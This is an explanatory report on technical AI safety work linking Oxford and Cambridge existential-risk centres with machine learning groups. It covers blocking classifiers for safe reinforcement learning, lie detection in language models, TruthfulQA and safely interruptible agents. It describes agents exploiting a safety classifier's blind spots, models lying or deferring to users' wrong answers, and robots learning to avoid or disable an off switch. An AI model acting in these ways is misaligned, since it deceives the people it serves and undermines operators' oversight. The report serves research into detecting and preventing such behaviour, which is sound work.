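# Technical collaborations between existential-risk centres and machine learning departments in Oxford and Cambridge

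## The centres and the machine learning groups near them

Between 2005 and 2016, Oxford and Cambridge opened three research centres concerned with humanity's long-run future. Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which has since closed. Cambridge opened the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which are both still open. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A war that killed everyone would count, as would a permanent world dictatorship. FHI and CSER came to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the main possible sources of such risk, and CFI works only on AI.

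Both universities also had strong machine learning groups, meaning research groups in computer science, engineering or statistics that build programs that learn from data. People who worried about what very capable AI systems might do were therefore working in the same two small cities as people who knew how to train AI systems, and often for the same employer. One might expect them to have done a good deal of technical research together. This report examines how much they did and why.

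### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied mathematics, AI and computational neuroscience, founded FHI in 2005. Its first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. According to journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small portion of the gift went to FHI, enough to employ a few people for three years. Bostrom wanted a place where researchers could work full-time on big-picture questions about civilisation, and FHI's staff did not have to teach.

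The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was attached to two parts of the university. Martin's money reached it through what is now the Oxford Martin School, an umbrella for interdisciplinary research, and the School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes the School as FHI's parent organisation. But FHI's closing statement gives its organisational home as the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its contracts and grant accounts, so computer scientists who took jobs at FHI were administratively part of a philosophy department.

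FHI's early staff, three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union funded. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, dates the institute's shift towards AI to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines much more intelligent than people. While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Technical AI safety is the study of how to design or train AI systems so that they do what people intend and stay under human control.

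FHI's members later began to attend AI conferences regularly and publish there. Sandberg, who had worked at the institute since 2006, says they did so because many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and because FHI's members were interested in the work for its own sake. The first reason makes sense because machine learning researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, so a paper accepted there had been approved by the kind of people who had doubts.

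By the end of 2015 the institute was looking for its own machine learning specialists. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) advertised four postdoctoral posts, in technical AI safety, AI policy, AI strategy and decisions under uncertainty. Applicants for the safety post who had a very strong background in machine learning or mathematics did not need experience of safety research, provided they were willing to switch to it.

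Money had been tight until about then. Sandberg lists £2.5 million from the Martin School up to 2014, £0.9 million from the reinsurance company Amlin for work on systemic risk in insurance, and £760,000 from private donors, which comes to roughly £4.2 million for the first decade. Funding grew after *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the 2015 grant round of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that was distributing money from Elon Musk for AI safety research, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on precaution. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, about three times the total for the first decade. The 2018 grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, though a large part of it stayed unspent.

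These sums are a poor guide to what FHI spent on technical AI work, because they also paid for research on pandemics, population ethics, AI governance and much else. Headcount is a poor guide too, because FHI's non-philosophers included biologists, lawyers and political scientists as well as people who could train a neural network. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and Ough writes that it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers and had outgrown the Faculty that housed it. From 2018 FHI also paid for doctorates in other Oxford departments. It shrank after the Faculty froze its hiring in 2020, and closed on 16 April 2024.

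### The two Cambridge centres

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012 to direct a small part of Cambridge's scientific talent towards human survival. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse. It had close links with FHI from the beginning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director.

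For its first three years CSER was more a plan with eminent backers than a working research centre. Its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, and the full-time team then grew to fourteen. Tallinn gave the seed money, and Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz added to it, according to *CSER funding update new sponsors*. A research grant described in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* ran from October 2015 to September 2018. CSER spent £789,000 in 2017–18, £801,000 in 2018–19 and £854,000 in 2019–20.

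That modest budget had to cover AI and three other subjects: biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The new staff whom the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) announced in an early-2020 report reflected this range. They were a specialist in communicating volcano risk, an engineer working on energy and water, a molecular biologist moving into policy, and John Burden, a computer scientist who worked on reinforcement learning (explained below).

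The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) did some technical work on AI but does not seem to have considered itself a leader in that work. An undated page on its website about AI lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as the places leading machine learning research into safety. The page describes CSER's role as shaping public conversation, fostering new talent and helping to launch new centres.

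CFI was one of those new centres. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a proposal that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed at CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described the plan in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. Cambridge would lead, with "spokes" at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. CFI would focus on making AI safe and beneficial in the long term, but its remit was wider than CSER's and included nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. The grant would create about ten postdoctoral posts across disciplines and sites. It averaged £1 million a year for four universities, which was too little to fund a large machine learning laboratory.

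The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had a machine learning researcher in its leadership from the start. Huw Price became director, and his deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering and a leading figure in the engineering department's machine learning group. FHI and CSER had nobody comparable among their founders.

CFI's administrative support came from Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, and the humanities have remained its base. In November 2023 the university put CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, within the School of Arts and Humanities. CSER and CFI have both published technical papers, but the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* says that the Centre for Human-Inspired AI develops AI itself, while the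 other two study what AI and other technologies mean for society. This description shows what the university thought the two centres were mainly for. A joint CSER and CFI programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, similarly aims to understand the impacts of AI, develop interventions and see policies put into practice. Both centres are still open, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI and Sonja Amadae as director of CSER.

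### The machine learning groups

Machine learning research at Oxford is spread across several departments. In computer science, Yarin Gal leads Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), best known for methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's answers are. In the same department, Michael Wooldridge works on systems of interacting agents, and Alessandro Abate works on mathematical proofs that an automated system will behave as specified. Michael Osborne, in engineering, works on probabilistic machine learning. The statistics department has another group, which shares methods and sometimes people with the others.

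Osborne had the earliest connection with FHI's circle. He and the economist Carl Frey estimated how many jobs computers might take over, as part of a programme on future technology that the Oxford Martin School started in 2011. Sandberg counts Osborne among the FHI staff whom the UK parliament invited to speak.

The two main bodies at Cambridge are the engineering department's machine learning group, where Ghahramani, Adrian Weller and later David Krueger worked, and the computer laboratory, now officially the Department of Computer Science and Technology. The engineering group matters more for the centres, largely because of Ghahramani and Weller.

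### Reinforcement learning, policies and ensembles

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit the data. Neural networks are the most common kind of model, and today's chatbots are very large neural networks.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. It has no set of correct answers to copy. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

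A hypothetical cleaning robot earns one point for each patch of floor it cleans. Near the top of a staircase, it can turn back early or clean right up to the edge, which earns three extra points but carries a 10% chance of falling. If the designer sets the penalty for a fall at 50 points, going to the edge is worth 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2 points compared with turning back, so a well-trained robot turns back. If the penalty is 20 points, going to the edge is worth 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +1, so the robot cleans to the edge and occasionally falls downstairs.

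This example shows two problems that safety researchers work on. The robot follows the reward it has, which may differ from what its owner wants. And unless somebody builds in knowledge of stairs beforehand, it discovers the penalty by falling. That is a nuisance in a household robot, but in a system that controls something dangerous, a single mistake could cause unacceptable harm. Reinforcement learning has become far more important since FHI began to hire. Developers of large language models now use a version in which the reward reflects human judgements of the model's answers, and Ough notes that Jan Leike helped to create that version after a period at FHI.

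One way to avoid some of the falls is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained separately on the same task. Suppose the robot carries five models that each estimate the chance of a drop ahead. On ordinary carpet, their estimates are all between 1% and 3%. On a very dark rug, unlike anything in the training data, the estimates are 2%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 88%. The disagreement is more useful than the 42% average because it indicates that the rug is unfamiliar. A cautious designer can have the robot stop there and call its owner. However, all five models may make the same mistake and agree on a wrong estimate.

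### What counts as joint technical work

Joint work here means a paper, doctorate or event involving at least one person employed or funded by a centre and at least one from a machine learning group at Oxford or Cambridge. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* is an example. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER wrote it with Weller, Krueger and others, and it appears in CSER's list of publications.

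That paper is about institutional measures such as outside audits, however, so it falls outside the second category, technical output. Technical output is work that proves a result, proposes or tests an algorithm, or measures a model. *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, qualifies because it mathematically defines an agent that does not learn to resist or seek interruption by a human operator, and shows that some standard reinforcement learning methods meet the definition. But Orseau worked at DeepMind, a company, so the paper is not joint work between a centre and a university group. Only work that meets both definitions counts as technical research the two sides did together.

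A person holds a dual appointment when they have a post or formal affiliation in both a centre and a machine learning group, as Ghahramani did. The University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016) appeared on the machine learning group's website. Dual appointments make joint work awkward to count, because the definition of joint work, read literally, would include every paper Ghahramani wrote while he was deputy director, even those to which CFI contributed nothing. It seems more sensible to treat the appointment as something that could lead to joint work, and then to look for that work.

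A doctoral student in an Oxford computer science group with an FHI scholarship also satisfies both halves of the definition alone, but in that case both institutions contributed, because the centre supplied the money and the department the supervision. The definitions don't cover informal influence. FHI had a steady stream of visitors and a room lined with whiteboards, and some ideas from there must have ended up in papers that never mention the institute.

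## Safe reinforcement learning and lie detection in Oxford Computer Science

FHI's work on safe reinforcement learning reached Yarin Gal's group, OATML, through Owain Evans, who joined FHI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015. Evans had a doctorate in philosophy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where one of his two supervisors worked on machine learning. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists talks to machine learning researchers in both Oxford and Cambridge in 2014, so he knew some of them before he worked at a centre.

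### Training an agent without a single catastrophe

At FHI, Evans worked on whether an agent could learn a task without ever making a disastrous mistake. Reinforcement learning alone cannot do this because it works by trial and error. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore put a human overseer between the agent and its environment. At each step, the overseer sees the current situation and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one and gives the agent a penalty instead of the usual reward. A catastrophe is anything the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. With a car that is learning to drive, for example, the overseer would tolerate it going too slowly but not hitting a pedestrian.

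Nobody can watch an agent for the many millions of steps that training takes. The researchers therefore recorded the person's decisions and used them to train a classifier, the "Blocker", to predict which actions the person would stop. Once the Blocker did well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently replaced the person.

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, defining one event in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. William Saunders and Girish Sastry oversaw the agents themselves, for about four and a half hours per game. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while those with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.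 In Road Runner, the scheme cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no Blocker. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as further training changes its weights. Once an agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer receives the penalty that taught it to do so, and it gradually forgets. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its preferred action, it stopped choosing the forbidden move. This is a good reason to leave a Blocker in place after an agent appears safe, at least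 while it is still learning.

The trouble in Road Runner arose instead because an agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, which it found easier than the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But an agent that earns more reward by getting past a classifier will still, in effect, search for the classifier's mistakes.

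The human labour was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. The figure is low because a new agent tries the forbidden move constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that well behaved, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they put the cost at a year or more. Evans, in the slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely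 and Efficiently*, gave three years for an Atari game of 100 million frames.

*Trial without Error* is technical work, but it is not clearly joint work. Three of its four authors listed only the University of Oxford as their affiliation, and the fourth was at Stanford. The Future of Life Institute and FHI funded it. Evans presented it at a machine learning workshop at the University of Oxford in 2017, and he also gave the talk at CFI in Cambridge.

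### Lava in a small grid

Two years later, Evans at FHI worked with Zachary Kenton, Angelos Filos and Gal at OATML on agents that learn from their mistakes in a simulator. There an agent can fall into lava repeatedly without human supervision, but the risk comes when it then enters a place it has never seen. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) examined whether agents would still avoid a familiar danger in new surroundings, particularly if they had trained in only a few. OATML compared this to knowing that a hot oven is dangerous even in an unfamiliar room. The paper was clearly joint technical work between the two groups.

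The environment was a five-by-five grid with walls, one square of lava and one goal. Reaching the goal earned +1, entering the lava earned −1, and doing neither within 50 steps earned nothing. The researchers treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and the lava as a catastrophe. In one version the agent saw the whole map. In a harder version it saw only the nine squares around it and uncovered the rest by moving. After training, each agent got one attempt at each new map and learned nothing further.

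The standard agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible move. The agent picks the move with the highest estimate, or Q-value. These agents could perform almost perfectly on 1,000 training maps and still walk into lava on new ones.

One of Kenton and colleagues' two main changes was to use an ensemble of nine networks with different random starting points. The agent averaged the nine Q-values for each move and chose the move with the highest average. In one of their examples, the lava lay immediately to the agent's left. One network gave the highest value to going left, which would have sent the agent into the lava, but the average favoured another move. A single network may badly overrate a dangerous move on an unfamiliar map, but most of the nine are less likely to overrate the same one.

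The other change was a blocking classifier, which did the same job as the Blocker of 2017 but needed no human labels. The simulator recorded whether each move had led into lava, and the researchers trained a separate network on those records to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. During a test, the agent proposed its best move. If the classifier's estimate was above a threshold, the agent proposed its next best move, and so on. If no move passed, the attempt ended.

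Both changes made catastrophes on new maps significantly rarer, even for agents that had trained on very few maps. Neither eliminated them, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in the version of the paper they presented at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. With more than 100 training maps, agents that used the classifier without the ensemble reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier rejected too many safe moves. This drawback may well be acceptable where a catastrophe is much worse than failing to reach the goal.

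### Why CoinRun was harder

The second environment was CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava, which let them train agents in 10 million steps instead of 256 million. They used proximal policy optimisation, a common method that adjusts the agent's policy directly, and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They then combined the five agents' choices by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities the agents gave to each action. Cambridge researchers later used CoinRun to study agents that learn the wrong goal.

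This time, the ensembles fell into lava on new levels about as often as a single agent did on average, though ensembling helped slightly when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the cause was the delay between mistake and consequence. In the grid, an agent enters the lava one step after choosing the wrong move, but in CoinRun a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in the air. Saunders and colleagues had deliberately avoided this difficulty in their Atari experiments by choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent.

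OATML offered another possible reason. One agent in the ensemble might plan to jump early and another to jump late. Either plan might clear the lava, but if the vote follows one agent at one step and the other at the next, the resulting run-up can suit neither jump. This matters much less in a grid, where nothing has momentum. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They also did not use a blocking classifier in CoinRun, where it might not have helped much because it recognises only actions immediately before the danger.

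### Asking for help

The ensemble was more useful in CoinRun as an alarm. Each of the five agents had a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from the present situation. Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a score

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is their mean, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they disagree), and α and β are weights that the designer chooses. The agent asks a person to step in when the score passes a threshold.

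In this invented example, let α be −1 and β be 2, so that low expected reward and wide disagreement both raise the score, and let the agent call for help when U is above 0. In one situation the five estimates are 2.3, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7. Their mean is 2 and standard deviation is 0.2, so U = −2 + 2 × 0.2 = −1.6, and the agent carries on. In another situation the estimates are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is now 2, so U = −2 + 2 × 2 = 2, and the agent calls for help. An alarm that used only the mean would treat the two situations alike.

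The threshold matters too. At −1.7 the agent would call for help in both cases, which would catch more falls but waste more of the person's time. Kenton and colleagues compared the share of real falls caught with the share of false alarms at every threshold, using one attempt at each of 1,000 new levels. When agents had trained on 10 levels and the fall was one step away, using the standard deviation as well as the mean gave clearly better predictions than using the mean alone. The advantage shrank when agents had trained on more levels or when the task was to predict a fall within ten steps. This limits the alarm's practical use, because it worked best one step before the fall, when an agent in mid-air may already be beyond help.

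Deciding when a person should step in is still a problem in robot training. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems that learn from human corrections rely on an operator to watch the robot, choose when to take over and supply the right action. The paper's method gives those jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps human takeover as a fallback. Saunders and colleagues had a similar aim for their Blocker nine years earlier.

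### Catching a language model in a lie

Evans and Gal worked together again on *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on large language models. It counted a model's answer as a lie if the answer was false and the same model answered correctly when asked in the ordinary way. This excludes honest mistakes. A model that tells a user the Eiffel Tower is in London is lying only if it otherwise says Paris. The 2024 conference version narrowed the definition to false statements that a model has an incentive to make.

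Their detector looks for a pattern in the model's answers to 48 yes-or-no questions asked after the suspected lie. It does not check the suspicious statement itself. Twenty-four of the questions were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten were simple factual questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 had no clear answer, and some were in a made-up language. After each question, the researchers reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie so that one answer could not influence the next. They fed the 48 answers into logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability.

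The detector can work even if the model doesn't confess to lying. Jan Brauner, who wrote most of the paper, gave an example in *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*. When asked whether its previous statement was accurate, a lying model answered yes 73% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time. A "yes" is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, but the lying model was more than five times as likely to answer no (27% against 5%). The detector becomes accurate by combining many such clues. Brauner reported that the most informative one was that models were more willing to say lying is morally acceptable after they had lied.

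The researchers trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that they had instructed either to lie or to be truthful. They used 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers, setting aside 30% of the data for testing. They then applied the detector to other models and other kinds of lie without retraining it. The results below are given as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

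| What was new to the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Topics absent from its training | above 0.99 |
| Different instructions to lie | 0.99 |
| Lies about one chosen topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3 after further training to lie (four versions) | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B after further training to lie (four versions) | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B after further training to lie (five versions) | 0.46 to 1.00 |
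| Role-play with a motive to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
| Earlier examples in which the answer was always "A" | 0.69 |
| A user who suggests a wrong answer | 0.42 |

The transfer between models is impressive for such a simple method, and Pacchiardi and colleagues said they did not fully understand it. But the weaker results matter most for safety, because a company is less likely to worry about a model that lies on instruction than about one that lies to make a sale or please its user. In the role-play tests, such as one where the model had to sell a phone with a poor battery, the detector was useful but far from reliable. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model went along with it, the detector did worse than guessing. The researchers raised that score to 0.74 by using the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its answers, but outsiders often cannot see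 those probabilities.

It is also unclear whether the detector recognises lies themselves. When the researchers took an honest model and replaced its correct answer with a false one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. Its score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. The detector seems to pick up a tendency to lie in the current conversation, so it can miss a model that lies once and then answers truthfully.

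The questions without clear answers were the most promising, because even a skilled liar would not know which reply looks innocent. Brauner noticed that lying models answered "yes" to nonsensical questions more often than honest models did, perhaps because "no" is the natural reply and a lying model reverses it. One reader found that GPT-3.5 normally answered "no" to almost all the ambiguous questions. Brauner replied that other questions without such an obvious pattern had also worked, but described those experiments as incomplete.

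The 2023 experiments covered short questions and answers, and none of the lies arose from reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. Other detectors use the activity inside a model instead of its replies, which requires access that outsiders usually lack. Common methods of this kind were still unreliable in 2025, and some transferred so poorly to new settings that asking the model whether a statement was true worked better.

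### TruthfulQA, written with a company

FHI developed its best-known test of language models without an Oxford department. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was a collaboration between researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, where Jacob Hilton worked. The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a common misconception. A language model learns by predicting human text, so it may repeat misconceptions that people often write. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods.

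This led Lin and colleagues to expect that larger models, which predict human text better, might do worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful description of a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest models in each family they tested were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

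The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, was truthful on 94%. Replies such as "no comment" counted as truthful, so the researchers also measured whether answers were informative. 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. This must have lowered GPT-3's score, but it does not explain why a separate family of models, which played no part in the selection, showed the same decline with size. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the decline, not the phrasing.

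Scores on TruthfulQA no longer decline with model size. When Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) returned to the test in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true and false answers differed in other ways too. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers only two choices, so that a model cannot succeed by picking the odd one out. *Judging by the cover* describes a classifier that can still tell true answers from false ones in the two-choice version without the question, using six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. A good score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak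 evidence that a current model is truthful.

### What each side supplied

The 2019 paper does not specify who contributed which idea, but each side's earlier work gives a fair indication. Evans had already studied human intervention and blocking classifiers at FHI, and had insisted on counting catastrophes separately from ordinary failures. OATML specialised in uncertainty, and Gal, according to OATML's profile of him, had taken his doctorate in Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani, later CFI's deputy director. The first two authors, Kenton and Filos, were also from OATML, and Kenton had already worked with Evans on a 2018 report about predicting human judgements.

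FHI's part in the lie-detection paper is harder to establish. Evans and Brauner shared the senior role, and OATML lists the paper among its publications, but the Oxford authors gave only the university as their affiliation. Evans had also held a post at Ought, a San Francisco research organisation, since 2019. Some of the work came from outside FHI and OATML. Three co-authors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Alex Chan (of Cambridge) and Ilan Moscovitz, were fellows of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.

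OpenAI supplied a co-author for TruthfulQA and academic access to GPT-3, the main model tested. No Oxford department could have offered that access, because OpenAI owned the model.

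## The theory of agents' incentives, from DeepMind to Oxford Computer Science

FHI's relationship with DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, was older and more mathematical than its work with OpenAI. Sandberg records that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011. By 2016, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, researchers from the two organisations met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. The review mentions no similar arrangement with any computer science or engineering group in Oxford.

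One line of theory from this collaboration concerns incentives, meaning what an agent would gain by influencing some part of the world or responding to it. The work began in 2016 with one researcher from each organisation. A 2021 paper in the same line had five authors, four of whom were in Oxford's computer science department.

### Switching off a robot in the rain

The two researchers were Orseau, at DeepMind, and Armstrong, who listed affiliations with both FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. They studied how an agent that learns from reward may learn the wrong lesson when an operator stops it.

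"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. If each job counts as a single choice, going outside is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the reward was set correctly and the owner would rather have the boxes fetched. A more capable robot might find another way to recover the lost reward, such as disabling the off switch.

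Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, began by no longer treating an interruption as an event in the robot's world. They treated it as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. After a history h of actions and observations, the robot takes action a with probability

θ I(h) π_stop(a|h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a|h)

where π is the robot's own policy, π_stop is the policy that the operator imposes, I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

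The robot's own policy, π, is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any pattern of interruptions and any policy the operator imposes. If the operator then stopped using the switch permanently, an experienced robot would do the job as its owner first intended.

θ has to start below 1 because an operator who always stopped the robot outdoors would prevent it from ever finding out what it could earn there. The price is an off switch that sometimes fails. One schedule in the paper lets it fail with probability c/log t at step t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the switch would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but the guarantee concerns only the long run.

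Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of Q-values, the estimates of future reward described above. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q-value available in the next situation
- Sarsa: r + γ × the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next

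Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, which earns no reward, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Next it will either fetch a box, for a reward of 1, or stand still because the operator has shut it down, for a reward of 0. Q-learning's target uses the higher of the two values, so it is 1 even on trips the operator cuts short. The estimated value of going outside is therefore about 1, and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa's target uses the action the robot actually takes next, so it is 1 on half the trips and 0 on the other half. Its estimate settles near 0.5, and the robot stays in.

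Sarsa needs only a small change. In Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe Sarsa, the target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. Without the operator's intervention, the robot would nearly always fetch the box, so the estimate climbs back to about 1.

The proofs for these two methods assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other. This rules out irreparable damage, which is one of the main reasons to want an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also considered an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer, that learns to act optimally in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. With minor changes, it too is safely interruptible, in a weaker sense that averages over time. They offered this as a counterexample to the argument, made by Bostrom among others, that a superintelligent agent may resist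 shutdown because shutdown would reduce its reward. The result shows that a highly capable agent can tolerate an off switch, but it gives much less assurance about the agents that people actually build. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, such as proximal policy optimisation, can be safely interruptible.

They also noted that some interruptions call for the opposite behaviour. If the owner switches the robot off at two o'clock every night, it should finish its work and put down its box beforehand. A safely interruptible robot acts as if no interruption were coming, so it might well be halfway across the yard at two.

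The paper attracted more than a hundred media articles. In the Future of Humanity Institute's 2016 announcement, both men looked forward to more work between the two organisations. They wrote together again in a 2020 paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward function, but other people developed the theory of incentives further.

### Three kinds of node

Ryan Carey became a research fellow at FHI in November 2018. The next year, Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind discussed at FHI whether the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl could help with problems in AI safety. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis (2024), dates the research direction to those conversations. A causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with rules for working out what would happen if somebody changed a cause.

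Orseau and Armstrong had examined particular learning methods. The new approach was to work out, from what an agent can see, do and is rewarded for in a task, what the best possible policy would have an incentive to influence, regardless of how the agent learns. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest early statement of this approach.

They draw each task as a causal influence diagram, which has three kinds of node:

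- A decision node stands for a choice that the agent makes.
- A utility node stands for a quantity that the agent is trying to maximise. No arrows leave it.
- A structure node, or chance node, stands for any other fact about the situation.

An arrow from a fact into a decision node means the agent knows that fact when it chooses. All other arrows stand for causal influence, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

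The test for an incentive to control a variable X is simple. In a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to a utility node and passes through X:

decision → … → X → … → utility

If there is no such chain, no choice of numbers for the rest of the model can create the incentive. If there is one, at least some choice of numbers does. The test can therefore prove that a design does not create the incentive, but it can only show that a design might.

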